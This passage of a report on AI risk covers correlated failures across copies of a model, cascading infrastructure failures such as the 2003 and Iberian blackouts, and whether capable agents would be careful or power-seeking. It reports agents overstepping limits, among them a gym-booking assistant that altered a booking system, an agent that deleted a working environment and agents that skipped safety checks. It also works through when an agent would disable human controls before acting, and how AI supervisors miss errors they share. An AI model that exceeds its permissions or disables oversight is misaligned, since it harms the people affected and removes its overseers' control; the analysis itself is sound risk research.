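where N is the number of copies, p is each copy's chance of failing and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second copy fails given that the first one has. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the expected damage from 110 to about 1,100.

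If a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, correlation between copies makes the catastrophe less likely. Suppose ten thousand copies each had a 0.1 per cent chance of releasing a pathogen. If they acted independently, at least one would almost certainly release it, but if they always made the same choice, the chance of any release would be only 0.1 per cent. Correlated failure is therefore mainly a danger in systems such as electricity, payments or medical records, where society can absorb a few failures but not thousands.

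### The beta-factor model

Engineers first had to deal with this problem in backup equipment, which is useless if the fault that disables the main component disables the backup too. Their most common tool is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a common-cause part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. According to a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. Nuclear plant analysts now generally use more detailed models, in which some components can survive, but the handbook still recommends considering the simpler model when data are scarce.

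Redundancy can add little protection when copies share failures. Suppose three copies of a model check every dangerous request, and a request goes ahead only if all three miss the danger. Each copy misses it 0.1 per cent of the time. If the copies fail independently, all three miss the danger once in a billion requests. If 1 per cent of each copy's misses are shared by every copy (β = 1 per cent), all three miss it about once in 100,000 requests, or 10,000 times as often. Adding a hundred more copies would barely lower that rate.

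Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives β values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for signal-processing units and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and devices such as valves. These values are kept low because physical equipment wears out at different times. Software does not wear out, so β should be much higher for copies of an AI model that receive similar inputs. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the beta factor model to software in digital control systems, but there is no established value for AI agents.

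### How similar are models' mistakes?

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation between copies directly. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between the errors of any two copies was about 0.70. The researchers converted this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

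N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

This comes to about 1.4 for both ten copies and a thousand. The market of ten copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time. Markets of up to 40 copies did no better.

Much of the similarity seems to come from training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared another model, Tulu 3, before and after this training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one.

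Using different models reduced the correlation but did not eliminate it. Across four small models from different developers, it averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. If these values also held for the 10,000 harmful choices in the example above, the expected damage would be about 68,000 units if every agent ran the same model and 40,000 if every agent ran a different one. Both are hundreds of times the 110 units expected if the agents' choices were independent. But the values come from two-option questions about popular misconceptions, which the models often got wrong, and the correlation for a rare and dangerous action could be very different.

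Larger surveys also find that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Random choice is a low baseline, because tests include tempting wrong answers that unrelated students would often choose too. The stronger evidence is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

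In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a stricter measure. They took the observed agreement between two models, subtracted the agreement expected from their accuracy alone, and divided the result by the largest value it could have had. Among 130 models, the more capable ones were more alike, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. They also tested models as judges of other models' answers. One large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 to 41 per cent. A company that uses one model to supervise another may therefore miss the errors that both make. Both surveys cover mostly multiple-choice answers, though,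 and neither includes tests of agents taking actions.

### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Similar behaviour does no harm if it is correct. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The models could see a signal of the asset's true value, and the price stayed closer to that value when the models did a larger share of the trading.

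The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high, and the effect reversed. With only language models trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its baseline. When orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price, they moved it in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured obedience. A real agent might be just as obedient, but it would usually also see some contrary opinions.

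In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that pairs of more capable models deviated from the sensible trade in more similar ways. Even averaging over unlimited models would have removed only about half the variance in these deviations. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so the evidence about capability is suggestive, but it agrees with the two larger surveys.

Relying on one algorithm can be harmful even without a false signal. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from a ranked list, with chance deciding which firm picks first. If both use the same algorithm's list, the firm that picks second has to take the second name. If each firm draws up its own list, the second firm can often hire its own first choice, who is better on average than the second name on a shared list. A shared algorithm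 can therefore be more accurate than either firm's own judgement and still leave the two firms with worse employees overall. Each firm would choose the algorithm anyway, because the firm does better by using it whatever the other firm does.

The loss in such markets may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on this loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Mistakes in hiring also do limited damage, since one firm's bad choice does not stop the others from operating.

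### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of computers. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. No AI agent was responsible, but the case shows how a shared fault can stay hidden and then cause many systems to fail at once.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature the company added in February. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. This caused no crashes at first because the test files and early updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The July update required a specific value, so computers that received the update tried to read the missing input and crashed.

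CrowdStrike had a program that checked each update before release. But the checker also assumed there would be 21 inputs, so it approved the file, much as an AI supervisor might approve an error that it would make itself. Several earlier updates of the same type had worked because none contained the trigger. CrowdStrike did not release the file in stages, a practice it adopted afterwards.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. The effects were far larger than this share suggests because of the kinds of organisation using the software. According to TechTarget, the outage halted airline services and disrupted health care and government agencies. An AI model with a small share of the market could be just as disruptive if most of a country's hospitals or electricity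 companies used it.

### Would variety or quick repairs prevent it?

Copies of a model usually do different work in different places, so most failures will probably not affect every copy. A flaw that appears only with an unusual billing record will affect only the copies that come across one. This variety offers less protection against triggers that reach every copy, such as a particular date, a major news event or a faulty update.

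Language models also choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Begin and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation between copies from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. Raising it to 1.5 reduced the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell from 71 to 62 per cent. They also gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, which reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. In the example with 10,000 copies, a correlation of 0.44 would still make the expected damage about 400 times what it would be if the copies failed independently.

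A more promising reply is that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw every copy at once, whereas nobody could correct 10,000 careless employees so quickly. This works well if the harm builds up slowly and someone identifies the cause. But withdrawing a model also takes it away from everyone who depends on it, and the repair may be much slower than the failure. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that after the CrowdStrike update, administrators had to apply a workaround by hand on each computer unless they could automate it. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 per cent of Windows sensors were back online after five days and about 99 per cent after ten.

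Using several models limits how many agents one fault can affect. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and were unharmed. If the 10,000 agents were split evenly among five models that failed independently, instead of all running one, failures would be five times as frequent, but each would do one twenty-fifth of the damage. The expected damage would fall from 100,000 to about 20,000. The advantage would disappear if the five models were on average about five times as likely to fail as the original one. It would also shrink if they made the same mistakes, as the surveys suggest the best models increasingly do.

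Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid variety in their equipment because it makes the equipment more complex and leads to maintenance errors. Similarly, a company that uses five AI models has to test five sets of updates and learn five sets of weaknesses.

Components that do not use a language model can provide some of the benefit of adding a second one. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method. It warns that if they all run on the same language model, their apparent variety could amount to "a single hidden bet". Its remedies include using agents from several models and adding ordinary optimisation programs that do not depend on a language model. A protective relay on a power grid is similarly independent, because it responds to the current in the line and not to any model's judgement.

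## Could AI agents that run infrastructure cause a cascading failure?

An agent that runs infrastructure could cause a cascading failure by using up the spare capacity that stops one fault from leading to others. The equipment itself can spread the effects of a single agent's mistake, so a cascade doesn't require thousands of agents to make the same mistake at once. Official guidance suggests that agents still rarely control grids or water plants directly, but they already make changes to cloud computing systems.

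### How a cascade works

Three power lines supply a city that needs 90 units of electricity. Each line can carry 40 units and normally carries 30. If a storm brings one line down, the other two must carry 45 each. Both overload, their protective relays disconnect them, and the whole city loses power.

Before the storm, the lines had 30 units of spare capacity between them, exactly what one line was carrying. But a failed line takes its own spare capacity with it. If n identical lines can each carry c units, they can survive the loss of any one line only if each carries no more than

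c × (n − 1) / n

For this city the limit is about 26.7 units per line, or 80 in total. The operators could still have kept the power on in most of the city by quickly cutting off customers who were using 10 of the 90 units, which engineers call load shedding. The two remaining lines would then have carried 40 units each.

An agent with a misspecified goal could get both decisions wrong. If one of the lines fails on average once every 500 days, a month's trial at 30 units per line has a 94 per cent chance of ending without an outage, so an agent that had to minimise cost and outages would see a saving and no drawback. After a line failed, it might hesitate to shed load, because each customer it cut off would count as an outage.

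### When networks depend on one another

Power stations need communications to coordinate their output, and communications equipment needs electricity. Water pumps need electricity too, and many power stations need water for cooling. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) illustrates the danger with a single power station whose failure shuts down the servers it supplies. Other power stations that rely on those servers then shut down, and the blackout eventually covers more than half the system.

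*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this process mathematically. It links two networks so that each node, such as a power station or computer, depends on one node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. If some power stations fail, their partner computers fail too. This cuts off more computers from their network, so the power stations that depend on them also fail, and so on.

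Their equations give these results for large random networks in which each node has four links on average:

| Nodes knocked out at the start | Nodes still working, single network | Nodes still working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and falls apart only when 75 per cent of its nodes are gone, while the linked pair collapses suddenly when about 39 per cent are gone. The collapse can also slow down enough to look as if it is ending. With 40 per cent of nodes knocked out, the working share drops to 39 per cent in three rounds, shrinks by only one to three points a round for the next nine, and reaches zero three rounds later.

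Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which make a single network more robust to random failures, make linked networks more fragile, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in another and fail when that node fails.

These thresholds do not apply directly to real infrastructure, because the model's nodes have no batteries or backup generators and are connected at random. The model also leaves out overloading, which caused the collapse in the three-line example. Its main lesson is that engineers who test each network separately can greatly overestimate how much damage the combined networks can survive.

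### Three real cascades

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began much like the three-line example. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), at 15:05 the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible faults. During the next hour the Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost three major transmission lines because it had let trees grow too close to them. Smaller lines began to fail as well.

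Industry rules gave operators 30 minutes after each loss to prepare the grid for the next one. FirstEnergy did not disconnect customers to reduce the load, partly because the computers that should have warned its staff had also failed. Just before 16:06 another major line disconnected. By 16:12 the failure had spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and split the grid into isolated pieces.

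The blackout affected about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The Task Force concluded that FirstEnergy and the organisations overseeing the grid could have prevented the blackout.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 left operators far less time. Generators in Spain began to disconnect at 12:32, and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports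 that the panel considered the system's inability to control high voltage a "key" factor. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage rises too far. If they had been holding the voltage down, it then rises further and more generators disconnect.

Portugal restored its supply in 12 hours and Spain in 16. They had help from hydroelectric plants and from power links with France and Morocco, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) by ACER, the agency of EU energy regulators.

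In the third case, which began in software, Amazon's AWS cloud had failures in its Northern Virginia region for about 14 and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces them to a program that updates the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Three copies of this program worked independently, so that one could fail without stopping the others. Each copy checked only once, before it began making changes, that its list of addresses was newer than the current one.

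While one copy was running unusually slowly, another installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the new list with its old one, which the other copy deleted as out of date. This left DynamoDB with no address, and the program could not repair the error. Engineers restored the addresses by hand a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

Most of the disruption came after this repair. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relies on DynamoDB and had lost its connections to many of those servers. It tried to reconnect to them all, but each attempt took so long that it expired and went back into the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted the system. New servers then went into service before they had their network settings. They failed automatic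 health checks, which removed working equipment from service until engineers switched off these removals.

The failure also disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS turned off the faulty address program worldwide until it could fix the fault, and is adding a limit on how much capacity the health checks can remove.

The official accounts do not attribute any of these cascades to an AI agent, but they describe safeguards that made the failures worse, as Perrow's theory of normal accidents would predict. AWS's three independent copies interfered with one another, and its health checks removed capacity when customers needed it. In Spain, generators disconnected to avoid damage, which worsened the shortage.

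### How much control do AI agents have now?

An AI that helps run infrastructure can advise a person who makes the decision, act after a person approves, or use closed-loop control. In closed-loop control, a system continuously reads its instruments and adjusts the equipment without human approval. Conventional automation has done this for decades, and AWS's address program did it too.

The most detailed official description is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with help from agencies in six other countries. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment in places such as dams, wastewater plants and factories. The guidance lists established and potential uses of AI at each level of a plant. The last column of the table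 below adds the type of control each use seems to involve.

| Level | Examples of AI use | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and other field devices | Supplying data to train models | None |
| Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state | Some closed-loop control |
| Supervision of one process | Spotting early signs of faults and alerting operators | Advice |
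| Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions | Advice |
| Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows and analyse plant data | Advice, or action on business systems |

According to CISA, language models typically work at the business level, while simpler predictive models work closer to the equipment. The AI that already has some closed-loop control is therefore mostly too narrow to plan a series of actions. But these are examples rather than survey results, so they don't show how many operators have given more general AI control of equipment. They also don't separate grids from water or industrial plants. The guidance also covers AI that is "actively updating control logic", so the agencies evidently take that possibility seriously. They expect vendors to sell more devices in which AI can change how equipment is controlled.

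Use of AI agents in infrastructure may have grown since December 2025. CISA (2026) announced in May that agents are "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments", which could mean anything from scheduling repairs to running a turbine.

Agents have more freedom in cloud operations. Amazon's Kiro agent, for example, had only nominal supervision when it deleted a working environment. A cloud outage can still disrupt physical services if hospitals or utilities run essential software in the cloud.

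Government agencies advise adopting AI slowly. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and sending data out of a plant's network instead of giving an AI system lasting access to the network. More recently, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its partners advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. They warn that unexpected behaviour in one component of an agent system can spread to later steps. CISA's guidance is voluntary, so an electricity company under pressure to cut costs could ignore it.

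### From a cost target to a blackout

Suppose an electricity company ignores this advice and lets an agent control a regional grid, with instructions to minimise costs while keeping outages rare. The agent could then cause a cascading failure as follows.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets a target in a way nobody approved | Observed, in other work | A gym-booking agent, described below |
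| It skips safety checks to save time or money | Tested | Agents in *The Memory Trap* skipped checks after noting that speed was a priority |
| It leaves the grid too little spare capacity | Conjectured | The grid's cost target gives no credit for spare capacity |
| Staff do not realise how vulnerable the grid has become | Observed, without AI | FirstEnergy before the 2003 blackout |
| One line fails and others overload | Observed, without AI | The 2003 blackout |
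| The agent delays load shedding because it counts as an outage | Conjectured | The outage target penalises load shedding |
| Power and communications failures reinforce each other | Conjectured, with support from models | Buldyrev and colleagues' equations |
| Thousands die, or the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | Conjectured | The 2003 blackout cost far less |

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a user who asked an AI assistant to reserve classes at an Australian gym. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve them further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The harm was trivial, but a cascading grid failure could start in a similar way if an agent treated a safety margin as an obstacle to saving money.

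Grid rules make the third step harder because they already require operators to keep enough capacity to survive the loss of any one component. The company could write that requirement into software that the agent cannot change. But the agent could still meet the requirement while leaving too little capacity, if it overestimated how much a line can carry in hot weather or underestimated demand. Training might reward such estimates if they usually turned out well. The agent's records would then show that it had followed the rule, even though it had been reckless through lack of foresight.

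The final step is also doubtful. The 2003 blackout cost the United States at most $10 billion, and a similar blackout would need to do 10 to 25 times as much damage to reach even $100 billion. This would most plausibly happen if the blackout lasted much longer, either because the agent had ruined equipment that takes months to replace or because operators could not restart the grid.

### What would slow or stop it?

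Protective relays make long blackouts less likely. A relay disconnects a line or transformer in a fraction of a second, before an overload can destroy it. This can spread the blackout, but it also leaves operators with working equipment to switch back on. So the transformers in the example at the start of this report would burn out only if the relays failed or the agent had raised the levels at which they act. Many modern relays are digital, so an agent with an engineer's permissions might be able to change those levels. It could not reprogram a physical interlock, such as a mechanical bar that keeps one switch open while another is closed.

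Grids can also contain a cascade by limiting how they connect to one another. Most of Quebec kept its power during the 2003 blackout. The province exchanges electricity with its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which transmit disturbances less easily. But the Task Force notes that such links cannot supply instant help when a generator fails.

Human approval works best long before a cascade starts. An engineer who reviews an agent's plan to run lines closer to their limits may have days to ask questions. FirstEnergy's staff had about an hour between the first major line failure and the final collapse, which would have been enough if they had understood the situation. The Iberian cascade took 90 seconds, too little time for anyone to approve individual actions. CISA warns that problems with AI that directly controls equipment can escalate before operators notice them.

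Once a cascade starts, recovery depends on people who can run the system without the agent. CISA recommends that AI-enabled processes be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills this requires. A reliable agent makes the problem worse, because staff get less practice and the company has more reason to employ fewer of them. Regular drills can preserve these skills, but they cost money and bring no visible benefit in a year without an emergency. CISA also suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

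Restarting a grid from nothing, known as a black start, is harder than switching off a faulty agent. Operators begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, often hydroelectric ones. They then reconnect other stations and customers in stages, keeping supply and demand balanced. Spain and Portugal could also draw power from neighbours that were still running. If all these countries had relied on the same AI model and it had failed everywhere at once, Spain and Portugal might have had to restart alone.

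A black-start plan should therefore not rely on the agent, or on any service that needs the grid. During the October outage, AWS's engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery. A grid agent could be unavailable simply because the data centre that runs it has no electricity.

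## Would an agent capable of catastrophe be too competent to cause one by accident?

A good engineer would avoid causing a blackout by using up a grid's spare capacity. An agent skilled enough to run a grid may be skilled enough to avoid that mistake too. This suggests a general objection to the idea of a reckless catastrophe.

One objection is that killing thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage takes great skill, and an agent with that much skill can usually predict what its actions will do. If it foresees a disaster, it has good reasons to avoid it even if it doesn't care about the victims. The disaster might ruin things the agent depends on, such as its electricity supply, and people would probably shut the agent down. An agent that wanted to go ahead anyway would expect resistance, so it would first make sure that nobody could stop it, which would be a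 takeover. On this view, a highly capable agent is either careful or power-seeking, and a merely reckless one is too incompetent to do much harm.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls stories about such accidents "self-refuting". In one of his examples, an AI system told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town to do so. He argues that these stories need designers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to misunderstand what people want.

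Marklund and colleagues agree that catastrophe takes skill, but in their model the risk comes from "extraordinary competence" at satisfying a flawed goal. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount in this model prevents catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Whether extra skill makes an agent safer depends partly on why the agent is reckless.

### Understanding people without caring about them

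The dispute over indifferent agents goes back to a hypothetical AI system that learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI suggested that it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Bill Hibbard replied in 2006 that a system intelligent enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, reviews this exchange and sides with Hibbard.

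Loosemore adds that an intelligent system would know it could be wrong, since its concepts would be vague in places and its design might contain errors. If it planned to make everyone happy by putting them on a dopamine drip and its programmers objected, it should treat their objection as evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. He also suggests that designers could include code that compares the system's plans with what the programmers said they wanted.

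An online reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, explains why Yudkowsky would not accept this. He thinks the system would listen to the protests and understand that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake, but would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted. In the grid controller's formula, better understanding makes p, the estimated probability of a collapse, more accurate, but does not raise w, the weight on the damage.

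Pinker draws the same distinction when he argues that AI systems need not seek power: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He also writes that the ability to balance conflicting goals is part of intelligence. But if an agent gives no weight to the people below the dam, their safety is not one of the goals it balances.

This shows that intelligence does not guarantee concern for people, but not that real agents will lack it. Loosemore points out that his opponents had in mind a system built on explicit logical statements, with one score to maximise. Nobody had built a general intelligence of that kind, whereas about seven billion human minds worked by weighing many loose constraints at once. Language models are closer to the second kind of system, so agents based on them seem unlikely to be completely indifferent to people. Partial indifference is more plausible. Many people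 are reckless at times, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been partly indifferent too.

Self-interest might still restrain an indifferent agent, but only if its goal extends far enough into the future. Suppose the grid agent's score depends only on today's costs. If it damages the transformers and people switch it off tomorrow, the shutdown does not lower its score.

### Skilled people and the Castle Bravo test

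Skill helps most when the problem is a lack of foresight, because a better model of the grid could correct a controller's estimate of the danger. But even experts can know how to make something happen without being able to predict all its effects.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a new type of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted that the test, called Castle Bravo, would yield 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), but it yielded 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an enthusiast's website, gives the designers' best guess as 6 megatons and their range as 4 to 8, so the actual yield was almost double their maximum.

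The bomb was the first American one to use a solid fusion fuel, lithium deuteride. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says the error occurred because the designers didn't realise how much this fuel would add to the yield. About 40 per cent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, and they expected the rest, mostly lithium-7, to contribute very little. But fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, which fuels fusion.

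The designers could therefore build a working bomb while holding a false belief about what was in it. They gave a range of 4 to 8 megatons, so they knew their estimate was uncertain, but they underestimated how uncertain it was. Repeating the calculation would not have helped if they relied on the same assumption each time.

Castle Bravo shows that experts can make errors this large when they try something new, though it was one of hundreds of American nuclear tests and doesn't show that they usually do. People will want capable agents to do new things too. Pinker himself argues, against the idea of an all-knowing AI, that an intelligent system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, at the pace events unfold. This also means that a capable agent may not understand a danger until it has encountered it.

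### Why skill may not stop an agent gambling

Better foresight alone will not stop an agent from gambling, and skill can make it gamble more. Suppose overloading the lines again saves $1 million a day but risks a $200 billion collapse, and the controller counts only 4% of that loss (w = 0.04). When the chance of a collapse is 1 in 1,000 a day, the expected loss is $200 million a day. The controller counts this as $8 million, which is still more than the savings, so it leaves the lines alone.

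Now suppose that a more skilled version, with the same w, monitors the lines so well that the chance of a collapse falls to 1 in 10,000. It counts the expected loss as only $800,000, so it overloads the lines. The true expected loss is $20 million a day, and the chance of at least one collapse within a year rises from zero to about 3.6 per cent. Its greater skill makes each gamble safer but also leads it to take gambles it would otherwise have refused.

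### Able to destroy but not to control

Even if highly capable agents were always careful or power-seeking, there might be an earlier period when agents could do vast harm but could not, or would not, plan against human resistance. A reckless catastrophe would be most likely then.

Uneven abilities make such a period plausible. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* asks how systems that outperform people at advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at elementary school problems. Pinker calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to particular problems. If he is right, an agent could be excellent at running a chemical plant and poor at predicting how engineers, police and governments would react to an accident there.

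Causing a disaster is also easier than taking over. To take over, an agent would have to succeed at many things and then keep succeeding while people fought back. If a takeover required 20 steps and the agent had a 90 per cent chance of completing each, it would succeed about 12 per cent of the time. It would have a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster that required only one such step. The agent might not need much skill for that step, because people have already built the dams, grids and laboratories that make large disasters possible.

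Pinker would reply that nobody will give such machinery to an untested system. He notes that rates of industrial, domestic and transport deaths in advanced societies fell by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. This is good evidence about frequent accidents, but rare ones provide few statistics to learn from. Careful testing can also miss a danger, as a month's trial of the three power lines probably would. Pinker also imagines engineers handing over "total control" all at once, but a company is more likely to add permissions one at a time as the agent proves useful.

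The objection's last step was that an agent bent on a destructive plan would secure itself first. Whether that makes sense depends on how long the plan takes, so the objection is much stronger for slow disasters than for fast ones. Suppose a plan takes ten seconds, and people have a 1 per cent chance of stopping it in time. The agent could try to disable their controls first, but that attempt has a 20 per cent chance of failing and getting the agent shut down. A skilled agent that cared only about its task would go straight ahead, because it would then succeed 99 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent. But if the plan took a year and people had a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, going straight ahead would succeed only 10 per cent of the time, and the agent would do better to secure itself first.

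Agents may also be able to plan against people but have no inclination to. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the instrumental convergence hypothesis, that agents will seek power by default. It notes that two critics, Gallow and Thorstad, mainly argue that this claim lacks support and do not make a full case that it is false. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider another objection, that a very capable AI might find more direct ways to reach its goal than accumulating power. They are not persuaded, partly because they suspect that massive power would often be considerably more valuable than moderate power.

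If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right, the dangerous period would end once agents became good enough at strategy, though nobody can yet say how long that would take. The critics think even extremely capable agents could remain reckless without seeking power, in which case the period might never end.

### Do capable models fail consistently?

The objection also assumes that a capable agent applies its skill consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this with his "hot mess theory". He observed that humans, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, often undermine their own aims, and suggested that AI systems might do the same.

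Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea by giving models the same task many times. They split the models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

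error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a power line should carry 100 units. One controller always sets it to 110, while another sets it to 90 or 110 at random. Both have an average squared error of 100. The steady controller's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The erratic controller averages 100, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. Either controller could destroy the line if it fails at 110 units.

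The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. They also trained their own small models for a mathematical task.

| Task | What the models did | How the researchers measured error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | Comparison of the model's probabilities with the correct answer |
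| SWE-bench Verified | Fixed 500 real software problems using tools | Unit tests that the code failed |
| Model-Written Evals | Answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept disconnection | Departure from the desired answers |
| Synthetic optimiser | Imitated a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a function | Distance from the lowest point |

Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need longer reasoning, which could have explained this, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, except in Sonnet 4.

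The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions but slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. In the synthetic task, where models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, meaning that models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

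Averaging o4-mini's answers on GPQA reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent cannot retry after taking an irreversible action.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In a blog summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the plant melts down. Their conclusion does not cover misspecified goals, because they believe the goals in their tasks were essentially correct. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias, or consistent error, to dominate as models improve. The study therefore supports the possibility of erratic accidents, but it gives no reason to worry less about an agent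 that consistently minimises costs at the expense of safety.

### Criticisms of the hot mess study

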